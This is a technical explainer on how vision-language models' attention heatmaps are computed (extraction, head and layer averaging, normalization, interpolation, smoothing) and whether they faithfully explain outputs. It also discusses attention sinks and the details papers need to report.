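# Cross-attention heatmaps in vision-language models: how they are made and whether they explain the output

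## What is a cross-attention heatmap?

A cross-attention heatmap is a coloured overlay on an image that shows how a vision-language model spread its attention over the image while generating text. A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as an answer to a question about a photograph. Attention is the operation through which each word in the model takes in information from other words and from the image, using numerical weights that set how much it takes from each. The heatmap displays the weights for the image, so it seems to show where the model "looked", and people often present it as the reason for the answer.

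*Understanding Multimodal LLMs* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) gives a typical example. A user shows LLaVA, an openly available VLM, a photograph of a dog and a pillow and asks, "What is the color of the dog?" Beside the answer, the paper's tool displays the photograph as a 24 × 24 grid, with lighter squares where the average attention is larger. The pillow's squares are lighter than the dog's, so a user who trusts the heatmap would conclude that LLaVA took the colour from the pillow. Yu and Ananiadou conclude instead that average attention may miss the true reason for the prediction, and they offer a different score, which picks out the dog. To decide between these conclusions, a reader needs to know what the squares measure.

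### From photograph to image tokens

Most VLMs consist of an image encoder, a connector and a language model. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) describes how LLaVA-1.5 processes an image. The encoder divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into a 24 × 24 grid of non-overlapping square patches, each 14 pixels wide, and turns every patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The connector, a small neural network, then converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words, which produces 576 image tokens, one per patch. Some models, such as BLIP-2 and Qwen-VL, have connectors that condense the patches into a smaller, fixed number of tokens, so a token no longer corresponds to a single patch.

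The language model is a decoder, which generates text one token at a time. A text token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. Each token in the sequence has its own vector, which the decoder's layers update in sequence. Within each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the other parts process each token separately.

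### Queries, keys and values

In an attention layer, every token that takes in information has a query vector, and every token that it can take information from has a key vector and a value vector. Learned matrices produce all three from the tokens' current vectors. The query and key decide how much to read, and the value is what gets read. In symbols:

$$O = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

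Each row of $Q$ is the query of one reading token, and each row of $K$ and $V$ is the key and the value of one token available for reading. The product $QK^{\top}$ ($K^{\top}$ is $K$ with rows and columns exchanged) contains a score for every pair of query and key, which is larger when the two match better. Each query and key has length $d$, and dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d}$ stops them from growing with that length. Softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results in its row. This turns each row into non-negative numbers that sum to one, called the attention weights. Multiplying the weights by $V$ gives $O$, which contains a weighted average of the values for each reading token.

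A heatmap shows the softmax weights and leaves out the values, $V$. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, object to explanations based on attention maps alone because the weights reflect only the queries and keys, while the attention computation also uses the values. Researchers have long disputed whether a large weight still implies a large influence.

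Each layer also runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices and attention weights. Yu and Ananiadou count 1,024 heads in the LLaVA model they study. Each generated word therefore has 1,024 different maps of the photograph, and the familiar overlay is an average of many of them.

### Two ways to connect text and image

Some VLMs, including Flamingo, BLIP and Llama 3.2 Vision, keep text and image in separate streams. Text tokens read from other text tokens in self-attention layers, where queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. Cross-attention layers, placed between the self-attention layers, take queries from the text and keys and values from the image. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, credit Flamingo with introducing gated cross-attention, in which a learned number, the gate, scales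 what the layer adds to the text.

When a dedicated cross-attention layer attends only to image tokens, the softmax makes every text token's weights over the image sum to one, even for words like "of" and "the" that may match nothing in the image. The gate is applied outside the softmax, so it doesn't change these weights. A layer whose gate is almost shut can therefore have the same sharp map as a layer that contributes a lot.

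Some dedicated cross-attention layers, however, attend to text as well as the image. *DEX-AR*, a 2026 paper on explaining VLMs, describes the cross-attention in encoder-decoder models such as Florence-2 as running from the generated tokens to a combined representation of the image and the prompt. The total attention in these layers is therefore split between image and text.

LLaVA, Qwen3-VL, InternVL and most other current models place the image tokens in the decoder's own sequence and have no separate layers for the image. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the order for LLaVA-type models: system instructions, image tokens, then the user's question and whatever text the model has generated so far. Each token attends to itself and to everything before it through a single softmax, which is technically self-attention. In these models, "cross-attention" means the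 part of the attention-weight table whose rows are text tokens and whose columns are image tokens. Zhang and colleagues use the word in this sense for LLaVA-1.5.

*Process then Retrieve* (2026) divides the table of PaliGemma, another VLM, in this way, with separate blocks for image attending to image, image attending to text, and text attending to image. In LLaVA, part of the block for image attending to text is always empty because the image tokens come before the question and no token can attend to a later one. The question therefore cannot change the image tokens, so any selection of image regions based on the question has to happen in the text rows. This is one reason those rows attract so much interest.

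Sharing a softmax with text changes the size of the weights. Suppose a photograph has only three patches, and a text token's query gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose also that the second design includes one earlier text token, with a score of 3.

| Token | Score | Weight in a dedicated image layer | Weight in a shared sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Patch B | 1 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
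| Patch C | 0 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Earlier text token | 3 | not available | 0.64 |
| Total for the image | | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The three patches keep their proportions, since softmax divides them all by the same larger total, but the image's total share drops from 1.00 to 0.36. An overlay that always gives its brightest colour to the largest weight would look identical in both cases. *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes an alternative to attention maps, cites earlier work on real models in which image tokens receive almost no attention in the deep layers. A bright heatmap from such a layer shows only how that small share is divided among the patches.

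In the shared design, the total attention on the image can vary, so it indicates how much a word drew on the picture. A purely visual layer cannot provide this information, and the usual overlay leaves it out.

### Where the picture comes from

The overlay is older than either kind of VLM. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) introduced a captioning model in which a convolutional network encoded the image and a recurrent network wrote the caption word by word. The convolutional network halved the width and height of a 224 × 224 pixel image four times, producing a 14 × 14 grid with a vector of 512 numbers for each cell. Before each word, a small network scored the 196 cells, and a softmax turned the scores into weights that summed to one. In the "soft" variant, the weighted average of the cells' vectors then helped determine the next word.

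To display the weights, Xu and colleagues enlarged the grid by a factor of 16, to the size of the image, and applied a Gaussian filter, which blurs the boundaries between cells. The smooth glow in their figures comes from this processing, since the model assigned only one weight to each of the 196 cells. They also noted that the receptive fields of the cells (the areas of the image that feed into each cell) overlap heavily, so a single bright cell reflects pixels well outside its square.

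"Show, Attend and Tell" makes fairly strong claims for its heatmaps. It says that the model learned "to fix its gaze on salient objects" while generating the corresponding words, and that the alignments between words and regions "correspond very strongly with human intuition". It also argues that the maps help people understand mistakes, and shows the regions highlighted for captions such as "A woman holding a clock in her hand". The evidence for these claims is a collection of example images. The benchmark scores measure caption quality, and no experiment removed a bright region to see whether the word changed.

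Xu and colleagues nonetheless had a better case than someone who shows the same kind of picture today. Their model had one set of weights per word, whereas LLaVA has 1,024. The weighted average was also the only image information added at each step to what the recurrent network already held in memory. But a map of the weights leaves out $\beta$, a number that the soft model computed before each word to scale the whole visual contribution up or down, much as Flamingo's gate does.

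### Faithfulness, plausibility and localization

"The heatmap looks right" can mean several things, and much of the confusion about these maps comes from running them together.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on explanations for language models, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A faithful heatmap marks the regions that drive the output. Heatmaps over images can also be judged on localization, the degree to which the map falls on the object that the question or answer names. Localization is the easiest of the three to score, because a person can draw a box around the object and a program can count how much of the map lies inside it.

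A chest X-ray shows how they come apart. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, imagine a radiology VLM that reports "cardiomegaly present", meaning an enlarged heart, with a heatmap whose hot region lies on the outline of the heart. Localization is good, and the picture is plausible to any doctor. Now suppose that the model would have given the same answer without the X-ray, because most questions of that form in its training data had the answer yes. Then no region drove the answer, and no heatmap of it can be faithful, however well placed. This is close to the behaviour of a real system. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that LLaVA-RAD, a VLM for chest X-rays, agreed with its own text-only answers 99.1% of the time. (Its actual heatmaps missed the annotated findings as well, so they would have failed on localization too.)

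A heatmap can also highlight the wrong part of an image and still be a faithful explanation. If LLaVA took the dog's colour from the pillow, the overlay that highlighted the pillow was faithful, even though the answer was wrong. Judging whether a map is faithful therefore requires establishing what the model used by a method that does not rely on the map.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* warns that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because people will act on it. In practice, plausibility is easy to mistake for faithfulness. Mall and colleagues measure how often the attended region of their radiology model falls within a reference region, and use this localization score as a "fidelity score for attended regions". They reasonably prefer it to pixel-by-pixel overlap, because attention can reach the right anatomy without tracing the edge of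 a lesion. But this score compares the map with a radiologist's box, which contains no information about what the model used.

### Who uses the maps

*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed research published between January 2020 and January 2024 on explaining attention-based multimodal models, such as those that combine text and images. It found that attention-based techniques were the most common way to explain these models, and that researchers mostly evaluated the explanations unsystematically.

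The demand for heatmaps is most obvious in medicine. A radiologist who receives a generated report wants to know which part of the scan each statement came from, and according to Sadanandan and Behzadan, attention heatmaps are the usual way to show this. *MEDIC-AD* (2026), which presents a medical VLM, says cross-attention heatmaps make models more transparent and support audits and error analysis. Harrison.Rad 1.5, the radiology model of Mall and colleagues, has an explanation tool that draws overlays from attention weights and, separately, from gradients, on the reasoning that agreement between methods deserves more trust than any single map. The developers describe these methods as exploratory and concede that attention weights alone are not faithful explanations. No regulator has cleared the model for clinical use.

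A second group uses the maps to crop images. VLMs often fail on small details, and Zhang and colleagues found that the model tends to attend to the relevant region even when its answer is wrong. They slide windows of several sizes over a map, crop the image where attention is strongest, and give the model an enlarged crop along with the original image. Cropping with a map corrected for the attention that a generic prompt produces raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 from 47.8% to 55.2% on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, and from 42.4% to 62.3% on V\*, a test with very large images. Questions about counting or about relations between objects benefited less, since a crop covers only one region. *LookWise* (2026) criticizes most training-free methods because they crop every image, including simple ones where the extra detail can mislead the model. It also investigates why attention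 fails to locate fine details.

Cropping only requires the map to locate the right region. If the crop contains the street sign, the method works whether or not the attention weights affected the model's first answer. The gains on TextVQA and V\* are therefore good evidence that the maps contain spatial information, but not that they explain answers. A radiologist's check, by contrast, is worthless unless the map faithfully shows what influenced the answer.

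Heatmaps used for debugging also need to be faithful. *LVLM-Interpret* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) presents an interactive tool for developers. A user who asks "What color is the man's shirt?" and receives the answer "The man's shirt is yellow" can select the word "yellow" to see the average attention from that word to each image patch. In one case, LLaVA's answer about whether a garbage truck's door is open or closed changes with the phrasing of the question, even though the picture stays the same. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the text, which influenced the words "open" and "closed" more than the image did. They based that diagnosis on relevancy maps, which the tool computes by passing scores backward through the model from the output, rather than on the raw attention weights.

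## How is the heatmap computed?

The computation turns a large table of attention weights into a colour for every pixel. There is no standard procedure, but most published maps follow some version of the steps below. The shapes are for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and 576 image tokens. $S$ is the number of tokens in the whole sequence, and $T$ is the number of text tokens whose attention the map will display.

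1. Run the model and collect the attention weights of every layer and head. Shape: 32 × 32 × $S$ × $S$ (layers, heads, reading tokens, tokens available for reading).
2. Choose the text positions of interest and keep only their rows. Shape: 32 × 32 × $T$ × $S$.
3. Keep only the columns that belong to image tokens. Shape: 32 × 32 × $T$ × 576.
4. Average over heads. Shape: 32 × $T$ × 576.
5. Average over layers and over the chosen text positions. Shape: 576.
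6. Renormalize, which means dividing the 576 numbers by their sum so that they add up to one.
7. Reshape the list into the patch grid. Shape: 24 × 24.
8. Interpolate to the size of the image. Shape: 336 × 336.
9. Smooth with a Gaussian filter.
10. Rescale so that the smallest value becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1.
11. Convert the values to colours and blend them with the photograph. Shape: 336 × 336 × 3.

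Steps 2 to 5 amount to one formula. If $A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,n}$ is the weight that text token $t$ gives to image token $n$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, the averaged map is

$$M_n = \frac{1}{T\,L\,H}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(\ell,h)}_{t,n}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $H$ the number of heads per layer. Adding up $M_n$ over all image tokens gives the image's average share of the attention. Step 6 erases that number.

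### Getting the weights out of the model

Step 1 is harder than it sounds because most VLMs never store the table. They use fused kernels such as FlashAttention, which are GPU routines that compute the scores, the softmax and the weighted average in small blocks and keep only the final output. *HAP* (2026), which proposes a way to discard unneeded image tokens, says FlashAttention and its variants are usually the default in current VLMs. According to the paper, storing a single full-precision attention matrix takes hundreds of megabytes.

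Many researchers load open models through Hugging Face's Transformers library. According to its documentation page *Attention backends*, all the available implementations perform the same computation, but the basic one builds the full attention matrix in memory and the optimized ones rearrange the work to avoid this. The default is SDPA, PyTorch's optimized version. Researchers who want the weights therefore select the basic version with `attn_implementation="eager"` when loading the model, and request the weights with `output_attentions=True`. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* lists the weights as an optional field. The library accepts separate settings for the image encoder and the language model, and in a LLaVA-type model only the language model needs the slower eager version.

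PyTorch's `MultiheadAttention` layer returns attention weights by default, but it averages them over the heads unless the programmer sets `average_attn_weights=False`. Anyone who uses the default settings has already carried out step 4, perhaps without noticing.

Extracting the attention weights doesn't always slow the model down. *VisConf* (2026) ran the same stored answers to 120 prompts through Qwen2.5-VL-3B, once with FlashAttention-2 and once with eager attention and weight extraction. The median running time with extraction was about the same for 8 or 16 candidate answers per prompt (0.99 and 1.01 times the FlashAttention-2 time), and 1.18 times as long for 32.

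Other methods get the weights without the full table. An attention layer's output is the weights multiplied by the values, so replacing the values with markers for the image positions makes the output equal to the weights. *When Vision Becomes Text* (2026) uses this method to get the attention from text to image while FlashAttention is still running. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work with a model that controls a robot arm. They save the inputs to one layer during the normal run, then recompute only the part of the table they need, which takes 0.8 milliseconds.

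The formula that Park and colleagues give for that last shortcut takes the softmax over the image keys alone, so the recomputed weights sum to one over the image even if the model gave most of its attention to text. This doesn't change the relative brightness of the patches within a head, but it removes the image's share of that head's attention before any averaging begins. The worked example below shows why this matters when a map combines several heads.

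### Which rows belong to a word?

A decoder predicts each token from the position before it, so when LLaVA writes "brown", the attention that contributed to that choice is in the preceding token's row of the attention matrix. "Brown" gets its own row only after the model appends it to the sequence, and that row helps predict what comes next. A heatmap labelled "brown" could come from either row, but the earlier row is the relevant one for explaining why the model wrote "brown".

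During generation, the model adds one row per head and layer at each step. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) saves the image part of each row as it appears, for Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.1V and two other models that write out long chains of reasoning. It stores the weights as 16-bit numbers to halve the memory, but a 2,000-token chain in a model of LLaVA-1.5's size would still need about 2.4 gigabytes. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) instead lets the model finish, then feeds the complete answer back in a single pass, which produces all the rows at once. It keeps only the rows for the content of the answer.

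Averaging over a long output gives every token equal weight, so the word that matters has little effect on the heatmap. In a 2,000-token chain, the position that predicts the final answer has a weight of 1/2,000, the same as every "the" and "so". *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) instead scores each token and layer for relevance and gives the more relevant ones more weight. This requires gradients, so the result is no longer a plain attention map.

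### Two heads, four patches

The result of averaging across heads depends on when the weights are renormalized. Suppose an image has four patches and the model has two heads. Head A puts 40% of its attention on the image, mostly on patch 4. Head B puts only 10% on the image, mostly on patch 2. Both heads put the rest on text.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
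| Head A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Head B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Average first, then renormalize | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| The same, scaled to 0–1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | |
| Renormalize each head, then average | 0.075 | 0.325 | 0.075 | 0.525 | 1.00 |
| The same, scaled to 0–1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 1 | |

Averaging the two heads first gives (0.015, 0.04, 0.015, 0.18), and dividing by the total of 0.25 gives the third row of the table. Renormalizing each head first gives (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85) for head A and (0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.2) for head B, and their average is the fifth row. With the same model and attention weights, patch 2 on the finished overlay is nearly as dark as the background under the first method and more than half as bright as the peak under the second.

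The order matters because averaging first weights each head by how much of its attention goes to the image. Here head A gets 80% of the weight and head B gets 20%. Renormalizing first weights every head equally, including a head that puts 99.9% of its attention on text. Both methods are defensible. Averaging first shows where the image attention went in total, while renormalizing first shows how a typical head distributed its attention within the image. Neither accounts for how much each head contributed to the answer. The same choice arises when averaging over layers and over words. The order makes no difference only in dedicated cross-attention layers that attend to nothing but the image, because each head's weights there already sum to one.

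Renormalizing at the end, as in step 6, doesn't change the 0–1 map because it divides every patch's value by the same number.

Some methods take the maximum instead of the mean. *Diffusion Instruction Tuning* (2025), which trains VLMs to imitate the attention of an image generator, tries both, separately for heads and for layers. With the maximum over heads, patch 2 in the example would be 0.13 after scaling, or 0.67 if each head is renormalized first. The maximum preserves a single head's strong attention to a patch, which the mean would dilute. If one of LLaVA's 1,024 heads puts half its attention on a patch showing a street sign, the mean for that patch rises by only 0.0005. But the maximum also preserves strong attention to irrelevant patches.

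Weights from different layers can also be multiplied instead of added, which can reverse the ranking of two patches. Suppose patch X has weights of 0.50 and 0.01 in two layers, and patch Y has 0.10 in both. Adding puts X ahead, 0.51 to 0.20. Multiplying puts Y ahead, 0.010 to 0.005, because a very low weight in one layer makes the whole product small. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025), a study of models that read charts, tried both and chose addition because it "captured more interesting artifacts". That may have been a good choice, but selecting a method because its heatmaps look more interesting favours plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

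### What the 0–1 scale hides

Step 10 computes $(M_n - \min M)/(\max M - \min M)$ for every position. This makes the overlay readable, since most of the raw weights are tiny, but it discards two pieces of information.

Scaling a map to 0–1 hides the image's total share of attention, which differed between dedicated and shared layers in the earlier comparison. Head A's scaled map is (0, 0, 0, 1) whether the image receives 40% of its attention or 0.4%. In the Hugging Face forum discussion *Validating Attention Map Visualization for Visual Fading in LLaVA-1.5*, a user averages the heads of layer 27 and finds weights below 0.0001 from the text to the image tokens. All 576 patches together therefore receive less than 6% of the attention. On a fixed colour scale the image region is a "purple void", and the user switches to a logarithmic scale to see anything in it. Scaling the same layer's map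 to 0–1 would give it the full range of colours.

Scaling also hides how much the weights originally differed. Four patches with weights of 0.249, 0.250, 0.250 and 0.251 have practically equal attention, yet their scaled values are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The scaled map therefore has a brightest spot even when the model spread its attention almost evenly.

Normalizing colours within each panel makes side-by-side comparisons risky. "Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning" shows its own model's attention next to that of an earlier model, and states that it normalizes the colours this way. Readers can compare where the two models' attention falls, but a redder patch in one panel doesn't necessarily mean that model attended to it more. A shared scale across panels would allow that comparison but leave some panels almost dark.

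### Interpolation and smoothing

LLaVA-1.5's 576 weights have to cover 336 × 336 = 112,896 pixels, or 196 pixels each. The simplest method is to paint each patch as a uniform square. Most overlays instead use bilinear interpolation, which places each weight at the centre of its patch and blends gradually between centres.

If the four patches form a square, with 1 and 2 on top and 3 and 4 below, and the first scaled map from the example (0, 0.15, 0, 1) is used, the interpolated value halfway between the centres of patches 2 and 4 is 0.58. No weight in the model corresponds to that number. The contours that curve around patch 4 also come from interpolation, so if a dog's ear happens to lie along one of them, the map seems to trace the ear. The model assigned one number to the whole patch, so the map does not show whether the attention concerned the ear, the collar or the wall behind them.

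Park and colleagues avoid enlarging the map for robots, because a wrong guess about an object can cause a collision. A separate segmentation model outlines each object, and the object receives a share of each patch's attention equal to the fraction of the patch it covers. They then divide the object's total by its area so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. Like enlarging the map, this doesn't recover any detail within a patch, but the scores still reflect the uncertainty.

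Smoothing can distort the heatmap more than interpolation does, because it can move the peak. For example, a row of eight patches might contain one isolated strong patch and a group of three moderately strong ones. A small filter, roughly Gaussian, replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. This can move the peak from the isolated patch to the middle of the group.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
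|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before smoothing | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| After smoothing | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

Patch 2 had the largest weight before smoothing, but patch 6 has the largest value afterward, so rescaling raises patch 6 to full brightness. Smoothing also spreads some attention into patches 1, 3, 4 and 8, which had none. This may be what the viewer wants for a broad object, since an isolated spike is often noise, but for small text or a small lesion the spike may be the only signal.

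The effect of smoothing depends on the filter's width relative to the patches, so a paper has to give the width. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) documents its gradient-based map well, listing a Gaussian filter with σ = 11, scaling to 0–1, the "jet" rainbow palette, and a 50% blend with the image. On LLaVA-1.5's 14-pixel patches, a filter with a standard deviation of 11 pixels would mix each patch heavily with its neighbours.

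Rainbow palettes can make a gradual change in values look like an edge, because their hue changes abruptly at certain values. "Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models" acknowledges the controversy about these palettes but uses one because it is the norm for saliency maps.

### From image tokens back to pixels

Step 7 is trivial for LLaVA-1.5, which takes a square image and uses one token per patch. But the grid covers the image the model received, which often differs from the photograph the user supplied. For example, if a photograph is twice as wide as it is high, preprocessing may add blank bands above and below to make it square. The photograph then occupies only the middle 12 of the grid's 24 rows. Stretching the full grid over the original photograph would show the attention to the photograph's top edge a quarter of the way down. If preprocessing crops the sides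 instead, the model never receives them, so the overlay should leave them blank.

Newer models complicate the mapping. Qwen2.5-VL merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token, so a token covers 28 × 28 pixels. It also uses dynamic resolution, so the number of tokens varies with the size of the image. A picture 1,120 pixels wide and 840 high becomes a grid of 40 × 30, or 1,200 tokens. The conversion in "Diffusion Instruction Tuning", which reshapes the list into a square with sides of $\sqrt{N}$, would fail here because 1,200 is not a square number. Swapping width and height is a less obvious mistake. It raises no error, since 30 × 40 is also 1,200, but it scrambles the map, putting the first token of the second row in the eleventh column.

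Extra tokens cause similar shifts. Some image encoders add a class token, which summarizes the whole image and has no position on the grid. Some VLMs also insert a marker at the end of each row of patches. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes removing the class token before reshaping, and notes that the reshaping is only for display. It doesn't imply that the model represents the image as a grid internally. By the time a patch's vector reaches the language model, the encoder's attention layers have mixed in information from other patches.

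Tiling means cutting a large image into pieces that the encoder processes separately. InternVL uses tiles of 448 × 448 pixels, with 256 tokens each, and adds a reduced overview of the whole image. An image of 896 × 896 pixels becomes four tiles and an overview, so every region appears twice in the sequence. An overview token covers 56 × 56 pixels of the original, and a tile token covers 28 × 28. Enlarging both grids to full size and adding them would give attention on the overview four times the weight of attention on the tiles, because each overview token fills four times the area. Dividing each token's attention weight by its area corrects this. A paper could also display the overview and the tiles separately, which would show whether the model used the detail.

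Computing a heatmap is even harder for BLIP-2, because none of its 32 condensed tokens has a fixed location. The map has to combine the attention weights from the text to the 32 tokens with the weights inside the connector from those tokens to the patches. Multiplying the two sets of weights gives a number for each patch, assuming that information passes through the connector in proportion to its attention weights.

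### Published recipes

The method closest to the plain average comes from *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026). For each token of the answer, it combines the attention to the image tokens over all heads and layers of the language model and projects the result onto the encoder's patch grid. It is fast because it uses no gradients. Hutchinson and colleagues built it to examine how VLMs read charts and other data visualizations. They evaluated the maps with a deletion metric, which removes image regions in the order a map ranks them and tracks the effect on the model, and they conclude that the maps are causally faithful to the model's behaviour.

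This result somewhat supports plain aggregation, since the simplest recipe could have failed outright. But it applies only to this recipe and to data visualizations, where a bar or an axis label often contains the whole answer. It doesn't extend to a street-scene heatmap made from one hand-picked layer and averaged over a paragraph of text.

Cai, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SA-GCS*, compute heatmaps differently to train a system that guides drones by spoken-style instructions. They take the attention to the image from only the words that describe the target, such as "red building". They average it over heads and across layers, giving higher layers more weight, then interpolate the result and overlay it on the image. They don't specify the layer weights, whose effect depends on whether each layer is renormalized first. If a middle layer gives the image 20% of its attention and a late layer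 gives it 1%, doubling the late layer's weight barely changes the raw average, but the late layer dominates if each layer is renormalized first.

Cai and colleagues also turn the map into a number. Soft-IoU compares a heatmap $P$, with values between 0 and 1, with a mask $G$ that is 1 on the target and 0 elsewhere:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\sum P\,G}{\sum P + \sum G - \sum P\,G}$$

The training example's difficulty is one minus this score, and the system learns from easy examples before hard ones. In the two-head example with the target in patch 4, the difficulty is 0.13 for the map averaged first and scaled to 0–1, and 0.36 for the map renormalized first and scaled. Without the 0–1 scaling, the map averaged first has a difficulty of 0.44 if it is renormalized and 0.83 if it isn't. The same attention weights can thus make an example look easy or hard depending on how the map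 is computed, which can change when the system learns from it.

Other work computes the heatmap from only some of the layers. *CAR* (2026), which selects the image tokens to keep when a model has to run faster, colours each token by the attention it receives from the text, averaged over heads, text tokens and decoder layers 13 to 19. *AnswerMap* evaluates the attention map of each decoder layer of Qwen3-VL-4B separately. Park and colleagues use a single head, head 3 of layer 12, which they chose by measuring how much attention every head gave to the correct object in four trial runs.

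| Recipe | Text rows | Heads | Layers | Uses gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson and colleagues | Each answer token separately | All | All | No |
| Cai and colleagues | Words describing the target | Averaged | Higher layers weighted more | No |
| *CAR* | Text tokens, averaged | Averaged | 13 to 19 | No |
| Park and colleagues | Robot's action tokens | One | One | No |
| *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* | Content of the answer | Averaged | Decoder layers, averaged | Yes |
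| *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* | Each token separately | Summed | A chosen range, summed | Yes |

The last two methods multiply each attention weight by a gradient before combining the results, so they measure something different from attention. The overlays look much the same, so a reader can't tell from the picture which method produced it.

### What a paper has to report

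Papers often leave these choices out. Wall and colleagues audited 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap method designed for convolutional networks, or close relatives of it to vision transformers, which are image models built from attention layers. Most of the papers didn't fully describe how they had adapted the method, either in mathematics or at the level of code. The audit covers gradient maps, but attention heatmaps require many of the same decisions about layers, tokens, heads and reshaping. To reproduce one, a reader needs to know:

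- the exact model, the prompt, and how the software resized, padded, cropped or tiled the image;
- the text positions, including whether a word's map comes from its own row or from the row that predicted it;
- the layers and heads, with any weights, and how the authors selected them;
- whether the map uses a mean, sum, maximum or product, and whether renormalization came before or after it;
- any gradients, subtracted baseline maps or deleted tokens, such as image tokens that attract attention whatever the question is;
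- how image tokens map to pixels, including merged tokens, overviews and special tokens;
- the interpolation method, and the width of any smoothing filter in pixels;
- the colour scale, and whether it is the same for all panels;
- the share of attention that the image received before renormalization.

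## Why does the heatmap light up places that have nothing to do with the question?

Even a carefully documented heatmap often has bright spots on a blank wall or in a corner of the picture. Kang and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5's maps for different words about the same photograph, and the same irrelevant patches stood out whether the word was "knife" or "cup". They call the image tokens behind these patches visual attention sinks, because they receive a large share of the attention whatever the question is. Sinks collect attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Highlights can also appear in the wrong place because an image token may contain information from outside its own patch.

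### Why models need somewhere to put surplus attention

Softmax weights sum to one, so an attention head has to distribute its full weight even when no token is useful. Language models learn to put this surplus on a few tokens that mean little, usually the first ones in the sequence.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues named these tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They were trying to save memory by keeping only the most recent part of a long text. With only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, Llama-2-13B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered. Xiao and colleagues say the first tokens become sinks because every later token can attend to them.

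There is good evidence that softmax causes attention sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that models of up to one billion parameters formed no sinks when they used sigmoid attention without normalization instead of softmax, so the attention weights didn't have to sum to one. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink to reach a low error on a simple task where the model should act only when a trigger appears. A model with ReLU attention, which can give every token a weight of zero, solved the task about as well and formed no sink.

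An attention head is effectively switched off when it puts nearly all its weight on a sink. The sink's value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing to the token it is updating.

A VLM inherits such a text sink from its language model, and some image tokens also become sinks. Suppose a query gives the text sink a score of 5 and scores four image patches: 4 for a blank wall, 2 for the object the question is about, and 0 for each of the other two. The table shows what happens if the wall's score drops to 0.

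| Token | Weight, wall at 4 | Share within image | Weight, wall at 0 | Share within image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text sink | 0.699 | | 0.935 | |
| Wall | 0.257 | 85% | 0.006 | 10% |
| Object | 0.035 | 12% | 0.047 | 71% |
| Each other patch | 0.005 | 2% | 0.006 | 10% |

Softmax divides the wall's freed attention among the other tokens in proportion to what they already have, so most of it goes to the text sink and very little to the object. But the overlay shows only the attention on the image and rescales it, so the object goes from a faint patch to the brightest one.

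### The first sightings in images

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet and colleagues (2023) found a related pattern in vision transformers, the kind of image encoder that most VLMs use. In one of them, DINOv2, about 2% of the patch tokens had norms (vector lengths) roughly ten times as large as the rest. These tokens appeared as isolated spikes in the attention maps, mostly in uniform background areas where a patch closely resembled its neighbours. Darcet and colleagues retrained the encoders with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't represent any patch. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared, and the maps became smooth. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by editing the neurons that create the high norms.

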